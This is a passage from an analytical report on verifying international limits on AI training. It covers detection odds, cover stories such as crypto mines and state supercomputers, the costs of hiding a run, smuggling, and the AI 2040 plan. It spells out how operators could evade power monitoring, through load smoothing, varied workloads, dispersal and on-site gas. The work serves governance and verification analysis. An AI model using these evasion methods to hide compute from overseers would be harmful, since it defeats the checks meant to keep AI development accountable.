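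However, a power meter gives only an upper limit on total FLOP, and only at a known site. At an undeclared site, the cap makes the run illegal but doesn't help anyone detect it. A fixed cap also becomes weaker as algorithms improve, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that this progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

### Does a longer run get caught more often?

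A slow run gives a verifier more time to find it. If the chance of finding a site is the same each month, and each month's search is independent, then:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − monthly chance)^(number of months)

The monthly chances below are invented to show how this works.

| Run | Length | Assumed monthly chance | Chance of detection during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 MW on H100s | 100 days | 10% | 29% |
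| 52 MW on H100s | 2 years | 5% | 71% |
| 10 MW on H100s | 10.4 years | 0.5% | 47% |
| 10 MW on the best chips of late 2026 | 2.7 years | 0.5% | 15% |

In this example, reducing the load to 52 MW halves the monthly chance of detection but makes detection much more likely overall, because the run lasts seven times as long. To keep the overall chance at 29%, the monthly chance would have to fall to about 1.4%. In general, slowing the run helps the operator only if the monthly chance falls by a larger factor than the power does.

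Stretching a run to cut its power from 380 to 52 MW probably wouldn't hide the site, since it would need large substations and conspicuous cooling at either level. Hiding is more plausible near 10 MW, where the visual clues start to disappear. Stretching is therefore most useful to an operator whose run is only a few times too large to hide.

Running more slowly may also increase the risk of a whistleblower. Spreading the reference run over two years would cut its hardware failures from about 137 a day to 19, so the operator would need fewer technicians but employ them for longer. If each technician has the same chance of reporting the run in any given year, the total risk from technicians hardly changes. But the core group of engineers and managers can't shrink as easily, and more of them will leave, fall out with colleagues or change their minds in two years than in 100 days.

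Rahman thinks some operators, including those training the most capable models, would still choose long runs, because using fewer chips reduces cost and visibility. The formula also overstates the benefit of searching repeatedly with the same method. A satellite program that misses a site because its cooling is hidden will probably miss it next month too. If half of all hidden sites were permanently invisible to a search and the other half had a 10% chance of detection each month, the search would find 46% of the total in two years, compared with 92% if every site had that 10% chance.

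Detection may also come too late to matter much. Inspectors who stopped a two-year run after 18 months could find a saved model that had completed three-quarters of its planned training, perhaps with another copy elsewhere.

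## Can a cover story explain a large load?

Even a run stretched over two years can need 52 MW, which is hard to hide. An operator could instead leave the load in plain view and give it an innocent explanation. Many legitimate sites draw tens or hundreds of megawatts, so the explanation might sound reasonable at first. Most cover stories would fail when someone checked them, because industries that use this much power also have products, deliveries and workers. The hardest cover stories to disprove involve real computing, especially secret government computing.

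### What else draws hundreds of megawatts?

The table compares six possible explanations, using rough typical figures.

| Claimed purpose | Load | Buildings and cooling | Deliveries and staff | Output to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Up to 500 MW; flat, but may drop when power is expensive | Sheds or containers with fans | Few of either | Coins |
| Aluminium smelter | 200 to over 1,000 MW; almost perfectly flat | Halls up to a kilometre long, with fume stacks | Trains or ships of ore; hundreds of workers | Metal |
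| Chip factory | 50 to 200 MW or more; flat | Cleanrooms, chillers and a water-treatment plant | Chemicals and gases; often thousands of workers | Silicon wafers |
| Scientific supercomputer | Up to about 40 MW; varies with the job | Much like an AI data centre | Servers; dozens of staff | Research results |
| Ordinary cloud site | Tens to hundreds of MW; mild daily cycle | Much like an AI data centre, but less densely packed | Servers; dozens to hundreds of staff | Customers and internet traffic |
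| Military base | Usually under 100 MW; varies with time of day and weather | Mixed, sometimes underground | Guarded | None that outsiders can see |

A fake aluminium smelter would be the easiest to expose. Smelters use about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium, so one drawing 380 MW should produce about 650 tonnes a day from 1,300 tonnes of refined ore. Analysts could tell from satellite images alone if no ore arrived and no metal left.

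A data center disguised as a chip factory would lack a real factory's water plant, workforce and chipmaking machines. Very few suppliers make those machines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML's order book would show whether the factory had any.

A real factory makes much better cover than a fake one, because only part of its electricity needs a false explanation. Inspectors would have to compare its output with its power use:

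unexplained energy = metered energy − (output × energy per unit of output)

A 10% uncertainty in a 1,000 MW smelter's energy use per tonne could hide a 100 MW load, which is enough for the reference run on the best chips of late 2026. The data centre's cooling equipment might still reveal it, since smelters don't need rows of chillers.

### Would a cryptocurrency mine be a convincing cover?

A Bitcoin mine resembles an AI site more than any factory does. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, rewards miners whose computers guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, so miners fill buildings with computers that use electricity and give off heat day and night.

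The US government has incomplete data on the country's cryptocurrency mines. *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), identified 137 of them. EIA could estimate the maximum load of only 101, which came to 10,275 MW, an average of about 100 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten give that figure as the total for all 137, but the true total is probably higher because the figure excludes 36 mines. EIA had both a location and a capacity for only 52.

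EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey to fill these gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026), EIA withdrew the survey in March 2024 after a legal challenge and has not tried to survey miners again. In March 2026 it announced three pilot studies of data centres' energy use, but taking part is voluntary.

Other records can fill some of the gaps. EIA used press articles and company reports to link cryptocurrency mining to five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. The plants' own filings with EIA then showed that their combined generation had risen sharply from 2021 and that they were using a larger share of it themselves. Such filings could help expose a data centre inside an American power plant, if the owner completed them honestly.

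An inspector who went inside would see at once that the site wasn't a Bitcoin mine. Bitcoin miners use chips designed only for mining, which can't train an AI model. Mining machines also work separately, so they don't need the fast network that connects the chips in a training run, and their power draw doesn't rise and fall together once a second as it does in training.

If an operator claims that a site is a bitcoin mine, inspectors who can't get inside could still ask for evidence of the coins it has earned. The Congressional Research Service describes a mining machine that makes 255 trillion guesses a second on 5.3 kW. A site with 380 MW could run about 72,000 of these, which would have made 1.1% to 2.2% of the network's guesses in March 2026. The network pays out about 450 new bitcoin a day, so the site should earn roughly 510 to 980 in 100 days, worth $30 million to $57 million at the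 price on June 30. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so the owner should be able to point to the payments. An operator could buy that many coins, but they wouldn't have arrived as mining rewards. A mine that rents its space to other miners would have fewer coins to show, but it should have contracts with those miners.

A partly genuine mine would be harder to catch. The Congressional Research Service also lists a less efficient machine that uses 25% more energy per guess. If the owner of a 500 MW mine declared those machines but installed the more efficient ones, the mine would produce the expected number of coins with 400 MW, leaving 100 MW for something else. An inspector could discover this by checking which machines were in the racks.

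Many mines also switch off when electricity is expensive. Riot Platforms (2026), which runs a large mine at Rockdale, Texas, reports $31 million in credits for pausing in the first half of the year. A supposed mine that ran at full power through every price spike would look odd. But a training run can pause too, so an operator could imitate this, though training would take longer.

Whether cryptocurrency mining works as a cover story also depends on the country. China banned mining in 2021, so a private operator there who claimed to be mining would be admitting to an offence. In the United States, some mines already attract the security services' attention. The Congressional Research Service describes a Senate committee report that would direct intelligence agencies to help shut down any mines that threaten national security.

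### Mines that became AI sites

Some mines have openly become AI data centres. Rockdale once had an aluminium smelter, which belonged to Alcoa according to Connect CRE's *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site*. By 2024 it had two cryptocurrency mines that could each need up to 500 MW, according to the EIA. *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD for $1B* (Wang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Riot bought the land under its mine, along with the rights to a 700 MW grid connection, and leased 25 MW of computing capacity to the chip company AMD.

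AMD has since doubled its lease to 50 MW. In August, Riot leased another 191 MW to an unnamed AI developer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). Riot says the new data centre will use its "existing, fully approved interconnection". If so, the same connection can switch from mining to AI without a new grid request.

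The planning rules of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, cover changes to existing large connections as well as new ones, judging by the title of its *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2026). An owner who wanted more power would probably need a study, but replacing cryptocurrency mining machines with AI servers that draw the same power might not count as a change to the connection.

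Rockdale is one of several conversions. The Energy Mag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* (2026) reports that Core Scientific earned $136.7 million in the second quarter from hosting other companies' computers, almost five times its mining revenue. TeraWulf earned $31.9 million from leasing computing space and $12.8 million from mining. Both companies publish their accounts, so the change was visible without electricity data, but a privately owned mine could convert without telling the public.

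Converting a mine would still require construction. Riot is building a new data centre for the 191 MW lease, designed so that technicians can maintain it without shutting it down. Riot expects to deliver about half the capacity in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. Smaller conversions can be much faster. AMD's first 25 MW was ready less than six months after the lease was announced. Satellite images should show new cooling equipment at a site the size of Rockdale, but someone would have to recheck a site already listed as a mine. EIA's 2024 list is now out of date because of such conversions.

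Some purposes stated in grid requests are too broad to check. Wang (2025), in *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*, reports that mines made up 8.8% of the 226 GW waiting for large connections in Texas. Projects combining a mine with a data centre made up another 1.2%, or about 2.7 GW, which is seven times the load of the reference run. The owner of a combined site could shift most of its power from mining to training without making the description on the request false.

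### When the explanation is true

Governments run large computers for weather forecasting, weapons research and intelligence. Such a computer does the work its owner describes, but may also be able to train a large AI model. Inspectors could confirm the stated purpose without learning whether the computer was also used for AI training.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons and draws about 30 MW. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 65 days, or less than a fifth of a year. The reference run would take about 650 days. In either case, outsiders would see no new building or load.

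How much an outsider can check depends on the work. A weather service has to publish forecasts several times a day, so it couldn't give its whole computer to a training run for long without people noticing. A weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency publishes very little. Nobody outside the government expects to see job logs from the US National Security Agency's data centre in Utah, which was designed for about 65 MW. That is enough power to perform 10^26 FLOP in two months if the data centre were full of H100s.

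Civilian and security work can also share a building. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates security threats, reports that China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang operates at least four data centres and serves organisations listed as military or intelligence agencies. The name on a data centre may therefore reveal little about who uses it, though this is not evidence of secret training.

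An agreement would therefore have to apply to state computers based on what they can do, whatever their stated purpose. Chemical-weapons inspectors already use a compromise called managed access, in which the host covers sensitive equipment and the inspectors check only agreed points. Inspectors at a weapons laboratory might similarly count the chips and measure the speed of the links between them without seeing any code. That would establish how much training the computer could do. To show that it had done none, they would need some access to its records, which the laboratory might well refuse.

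### Could Beijing's military complex shelter an AI project?

In January 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a military complex about 30 km south-west of Beijing. AsiaNews (2025) says that the site covers at least 1,500 acres, that US intelligence expects it to be a wartime command centre, and that the authorities ban drones and photographs there. NDTV's *China Building Military Facility 10 Times Bigger Than Pentagon* says that construction began in mid-2024 and that satellite images show deep excavations.

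Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that the complex could also hold a secret data centre for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A command centre would explain the guards, and satellites can't see underground. A nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. Webster also argues that the largest training runs work best on a single campus, and that the site has room for one.

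Based on a preliminary, non-specialist look, Webster says there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the complex. He adds that China would try to conceal any evidence of a secret project. That is true, so finding nothing hardly counts against there being one.

His other points show only that a data centre could fit. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the reference run's chips would need about 14 acres of floor space, so thousands of other Chinese sites have enough room. A single campus is also less necessary now that Google has trained a model across four regions.

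The lake might reveal the heat instead of masking it. By a rough calculation, releasing 380 MW of heat into a lake of one square kilometre would keep it about 10°C warmer than normal. Thermal satellites could detect that, especially in a Beijing winter. But they would show only that something underground was producing a lot of heat, and a command centre also has computers and generators that produce heat.

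Electricity evidence would be just as ambiguous. A very large substation would make a large training run more plausible, although a bunker complex also needs plenty of spare supply. A small substation would make such a run less likely but wouldn't rule it out, because the site could have buried cables or its own generators. Records of chip deliveries or testimony from someone who worked there would be far more informative.

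Outsiders know much more about a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Its cooling equipment is visible, and its owner has described it as a site for large language models. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates from satellite images and the cooling equipment that the campus has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 MW, not counting cooling. Epoch thinks it uses Huawei chips. At the same efficiency, the reference run would need about 520 MW before cooling, so a state limited to such chips would have a larger load to explain.

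### How false stories about nuclear sites failed

In 1960, an Israeli official told American diplomats that a large construction site near Dimona was a textile plant. By that December, photographs and a report from a visiting American scientist had convinced US intelligence that the site was a nuclear reactor.

Israel then said the reactor was for peaceful research, which was much harder to disprove because the same reactor can serve both research and military purposes. American inspectors visited repeatedly during the 1960s, on terms Israel controlled, and did not find the underground plant for extracting plutonium. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, exposed the plant in 1986 by giving his photographs to the *Sunday Times*.

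In Iran, a workshop called Kalaye Electric passed as a watch factory. An Iranian opposition group named it as a nuclear site in February 2003, and the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to take samples. Iran refused for months and renovated the building. When inspectors took swabs in August, they still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran admitted in October that it had tested enrichment centrifuges there.

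Training an AI model leaves no such residue. If an operator removed the servers before inspectors arrived, the inspectors could tell from the empty halls how much power and cooling the site had, but not what the computers had done. They would also need access much sooner than in Iran, where the delay of about six months was longer than the whole reference run.

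## How much more does hiding cost, and does the cost deter?

Servers make up most of a data centre's cost and are far more expensive than the electricity they use. Hiding a training run by using extra electricity therefore adds a few per cent to the cost of the reference run, while using extra chips can more than double it. Neither cost is likely to deter a state that badly wants the model.

### What does an openly declared run cost?

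Chips are the largest cost. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. Those servers were smuggled, but Rahman's estimates imply about the same price for chips with servers and networking. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives $40,000 for an H100. The building and electricity prices below are round assumptions for the United States.

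| Item | Price used | Spending up front | Cost of the 100-day run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $50,000 per H100, lasting 5 years | $14.5 billion | $795 million | 80% |
| Buildings, cooling and grid connection | $12 million per MW, lasting 15 years | $4.6 billion | $83 million | 8% |
| Electricity | 8 cents per kWh | None | $72 million | 7% |
| Upkeep and site staff | Assumed | None | $50 million | 5% |
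| Total | | $19.1 billion | $1.0 billion | 100% |

The cost of the run includes only 100 days of wear on the chips and buildings, because the operator can use them for other work afterwards. The upkeep figure is a guess that brings hardware to 80% of the total, the share assumed in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* The table leaves out researchers' pay, data and failed experiments. Including these would make electricity's share smaller.

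Electricity is therefore about 7% of the cost. It would be 9% if the chips cost $40,000 each, and 5% for a customer who rented them at $2 per chip-hour. The price of electricity would have to rise about fifteenfold to double the cost of the run.

Newer chips would make the run cheaper but wouldn't greatly change this. If computing per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since the H100, in line with Epoch's trend, an H100-equivalent now costs about $10,000. With the load down to 100 MW, the run would cost a little over $200 million, and electricity would be about 9% of that.

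### What does each way of hiding add?

Generating power on site might not make the run more expensive. At an assumed $4 per million Btu, gas for the reference run would cost about $35 million, half the grid bill. Enough engines to supply 380 MW, with spares, would cost about $0.9 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt. If they last 15 years, the share for the run's 100 days is $16 million. Batteries and rushed deliveries could raise the price, but even if on-site power cost twice as much as grid power, the run would cost only 7% more.

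Dispersal is expensive because it needs many more chips, about 2.4 times as many for the 92 sites of 10 MW estimated earlier and more than four times as many for 1,600 sites of 1 MW. The operator might avoid some construction, though. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, many existing data centres already have enough power for one part of a dispersed run.

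Moving abroad mostly changes who sells or rents the chips. The smuggled servers in CNAS's example cost about as much per chip as Rahman assumes for ordinary hardware, which suggests that middlemen don't always add much to the price. A 25% markup on the chips would add about $200 million.

At a metered site, smoothing the load with dummy work reduces performance by less than 3%, while varying the work in each iteration took 93% more computation in a small experiment. Evading simpler detectors adds less overhead. Kimpson and colleagues found that varying the work hid 88% of five-minute windows from tests for a fixed frequency, without slowing the chips.

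The table compares each strategy with the declared run on H100s. A hidden run that needs more computation can use more chips or run longer.

| Strategy | Extra cost | Extra chips | Extra time | Main traces left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas power | Up to $70 million | None | None, once built | Gas deliveries, generators, heat | Assumed prices |
| 92 sites of 10 MW | $1.4 billion | 420,000 | None | Chip purchases, staff at every site | Extrapolated from experiments |
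| 1,600 sites of 1 MW | $3.2 billion | 940,000 | None | Chip purchases, far more staff | Extrapolated from experiments |
| Foreign site | Up to $200 million | None | None | Export and payment records, the host's grid data | Assumed markup |
| Inside a cloud company's own fleet | Almost none | None | None | Job logs, displaced customers, engineers | Assumed |
| Smoothing with dummy work | $40 million | 9,000 | or 3 days | Software; perhaps the rhythm itself | Measured on a large cluster |
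| Varying the work | $0.9 billion | 270,000 | or 93 days | Rhythm still detectable in most runs | Cost measured on a tiny model; detection simulated |
| Disguise against probes on single chips | $0.4–2.3 billion | 120,000–670,000 | or 40–230 days | Brief dips when the model updates | Measured on one chip |
| Stretching to two years | Almost none | 250,000 fewer | 630 days | A 52 MW site, long-serving staff | Calculated |

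### Is it really cheaper to waste power than chips?

Using 1% more electricity adds about $0.7 million to the cost of the reference run. Using 1% more chip-time adds about $10 million, because the operator also pays for more hardware, buildings and upkeep. So wasting chip-time costs about 14 times as much as wasting the same proportion of electricity, and no plausible electricity price would reverse that.

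The effect of added time is harder to assess. Stretching the run to two years cuts upfront spending on chips and buildings by about $16.5 billion but delays the model by 630 days. A company could lose nearly all of the model's value to that delay, but a state might lose very little if an agreement had slowed everyone else.

Hardware that sits unused after the run could cost more than any strategy in the table. A cloud company that hides a run in its own fleet can rent the chips to customers the next day, but an operator who builds a secret site may not dare to. If the site were useless afterwards, the operator would have spent the full $19 billion on one model. A state is more likely to find further secret work for the site, such as running the finished model.

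### What happens when an operator combines strategies?

When an operator combines strategies that need extra computation, their costs multiply. Suppose the operator spreads the run over 10 MW sites and also varies the work in each iteration. Varying the work requires 93% more computation, so the run needs more sites, which reduces efficiency further. By the same rough scaling, the run would need about 207 sites and 1.6 million H100s, and would cost $5.5 billion. Adding the two separate premiums to the cost of the declared run would give only $3.4 billion.

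Few operators would need both, since undeclared sites have no inspectors' meters. A more sensible combination is to use several sites and train more slowly, which lets a patient operator disperse a run quite cheaply. Over two years, the reference run would need only about eight 10 MW sites and 60,000 H100s in total. It would cost about $1.5 billion, compared with $2.4 billion for the 100-day run on 92 sites, and the upfront spending would be $3.9 billion instead of about $46 billion.

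The costs of the low-cost strategies add together, so a foreign site with its own gas plant and a smoothed load would cost at most about $310 million more than the declared run. But the operator would depend on a turbine supplier, a gas company, a chip importer and officials in the host country. If three of them each had an independent 20% chance of exposing the run, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 49%. Adding a strategy can therefore make a run easier to catch, if the people it involves are more likely to expose the run than the evidence it removes.

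### When does hiding pay?

A simple condition brings the costs and risks together. Hiding pays if:

(1 − p)B − pS > K

Here p is the chance of being caught, B is the benefit of getting away with it, S is the penalty, and K is the extra cost of hiding. Rearranging gives the chance of detection at which hiding stops being worthwhile:

break-even chance = (B − K) ÷ (B + S)

The definitions of B and K depend on the rule. If the law only requires a company to declare the run, the company can legally train the same model by declaring it, so B is the value of secrecy alone and K is the extra cost of hiding the run instead of declaring it. Under a ban, the company can't legally train the model at all, so B is the value of the model and K is the full cost of the hidden run.

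The benefits and penalties below are invented. For a state, the dollar amounts represent military and political advantages that have no market price. The last three columns give the break-even chance for each of three ways of hiding.

| Operator and rule | B | S | Smoothed run in an existing fleet | 92 sites of 10 MW | New secret site, useless afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that must declare | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% | Never pays | Never pays |
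| Company facing a ban | $10 billion | $20 billion | 30% | 25% | Never pays |
| State facing a ban | $200 billion | $100 billion | 66% | 66% | 60% |

Cost strongly deters the company that only has to declare its run, because almost any extra cost exceeds what secrecy is worth to it. Under a ban, using 92 sites instead of an existing fleet more than doubles the company's costs but lowers its break-even chance by only five percentage points. The same change makes almost no difference for the state.

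An operator may also choose an expensive strategy because it reduces the chance of being caught. Extra spending is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than:

extra spending ÷ (B + S)

Dispersal is worth $1.4 billion to the company facing a ban if it cuts the chance of being caught by about five percentage points, and to the state if it cuts that chance by half a point. A state that looks likely to be caught using a cheap method may therefore buy a better one.

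Catching the operator late weakens deterrence much more than lowering the cost of hiding does. The condition assumes that a caught operator loses the model. If inspectors arrive after the run has finished and a copy survives, the operator keeps the benefit B and incurs only the penalty S. The state in the table would then gain from the run even if it were certain to be caught, because its B exceeds S. To deter such a state, a verifier has to find the run before it ends or threaten a penalty larger than the benefit.

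### Have penalties deterred chip smugglers?

Nobody has published a case of an operator hiding a large training run from an international agreement, so the closest evidence comes from smuggling that evades American export controls on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, about as many as the reference run needs.

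This smuggling took place despite criminal penalties. CNAS reports that sellers in China worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad, and that some said controlled chips were straightforward to get. But these chips went to many buyers, and many small smugglers are harder to deter than one operator who could lose a single large site.

Some buyers have also faced little or no penalty. The think tank FDD (2026) reports that guidance from the US Commerce Department lets firms that bought controlled computing equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. If the company in the table that faces a ban expected similar treatment and S fell to zero, its break-even chance for a run in its own fleet would rise from 30% to 90%.

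### How many chips could a state divert?

The most detailed public estimates of what a secret project could achieve come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human experts) until 2040. Its authors put the chance of such a plan happening at 3% to 15%, according to *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide by a Japanese consultancy (Hamamoto, 2026).

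The plan's supplement on covert projects models a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It estimates that, if both sides were competent, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate covers hardware hidden at the start of the deal, not the chance that the project stays hidden for years.

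Power monitoring would have only a supporting role in finding the chips. Hamamoto describes the steps:

1. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their purchases and sales.
2. Within a year, inspectors account for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing.
3. About 1% of sales remain untraced. Satellite images later help locate data centres containing half of those chips.
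4. Both governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who reports the remaining 0.5%.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, puts the hidden share at 1.5% instead.

Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic. They treat the roughly one million chips that might remain untraced as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That is about 5% of the chips they count, more than three times the top of the AI Futures Project's range. But they relied on public data, while the plan assumes both governments can question chipmakers and inspect each other's sites.

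Even a small percentage can be a lot of chips. ChinaTalk cites an Epoch estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while the AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

| World total (H100-equivalents) | 0.1% diverted | 1.4% diverted | Time to complete the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (ChinaTalk) | 20,000 | 280,000 | About 100 days to 4 years |
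| 200 million (scenario, 2029) | 200,000 | 2.8 million | 10 to 145 days |

By 2029, even the low estimate would be enough to complete the reference run in about five months. The AI Futures Project claims only that a project of this size would be far too small to overtake the leaders quickly, not that it would be harmless.

### Why would a small project fall behind?

A developer needs chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a project with few chips also makes fewer discoveries. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents while roughly 100 million are used for AI research worldwide. Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% of computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

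In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone replying on the team's behalf says that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use legally available expert-level AI systems for its research, because their use would be monitored under the deal. The person gives such a project around a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

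That estimate depends heavily on how quickly software improves. If the project's chips stay the same and better algorithms reach it freely, the time it needs to match what the leading laboratories could train before the deal is roughly:

years to catch up = ln(30) ÷ ln(yearly software gain)

If software improved threefold a year, the project would catch up with the old leaders in about three years. At tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess for the recent rate, it would take a year and a half. The gap would last a decade only if software improved no more than about 1.4-fold a year. Matching the old leaders is much easier than overtaking the new ones, whose legal data centres would keep growing, but it would still give the project a dangerous model.

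### Would published research help the secret project?

The plan could make this problem worse, because it would require developers to publish almost all their research. A secret project could then copy the algorithms without doing the experiments. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes slowing algorithmic progress and letting AI improve mainly through larger data centres, which governments can count and switch off. This is sensible but limited, because governments can count chips much more reliably than they can control what researchers discover.

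A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that open research could produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants to restrict publication to prevent this. Another participant replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find such an algorithm. The team's supporters also think such sudden breakthroughs have been rare. That is reasonable evidence for the near future, but a single exception could invalidate the whole estimate.

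Secrecy would be a poor defence against the two states in the deal, because the critic suggests placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Both governments would then learn about any breakthrough and could use it secretly. Limiting the total number of chips might work better. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents in 2029 instead of 200 million, a state that diverted 1.4% would have a tenth as many to hide.

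Alexander accepts that better chips and algorithms would eventually defeat the plan. He writes that a deal that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible once a dangerous model needs only the equipment of a university laboratory, which he expects within a few decades. Power-based detection would fail much earlier, because a load far larger than a university laboratory's can already look like an ordinary business's.

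### Would anyone enforce the penalty?

Some people doubt that states would cheat on a large scale. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that its own proposed agreement would make large secret projects harder. A state would also risk more than a fine, because rivals that feared a secret AI project might sabotage or bomb it. If S were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the state in the earlier table would stop hiding once its chance of being caught reached about 17%.

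*AI 2040* tries to build a large penalty into the deal. Hamamoto explains that China would put new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put some of its own in Mongolia, where the other country could more easily threaten them. Each country would expect to lose that computing capacity if the deal collapsed. This raises S without a court or a vote, but only if both governments agree to place such valuable equipment within a rival's reach.

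In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that monitoring can show a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He adds that each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the meters and the inspectors.

The team itself estimates about a 50% chance that the deal will dissolve or become much weaker before 2040. That risk weakens deterrence by making a secret project more valuable as insurance, since the project would give its owner a head start if the race resumed. The penalty also deters less if there may be no agreement left to enforce it.
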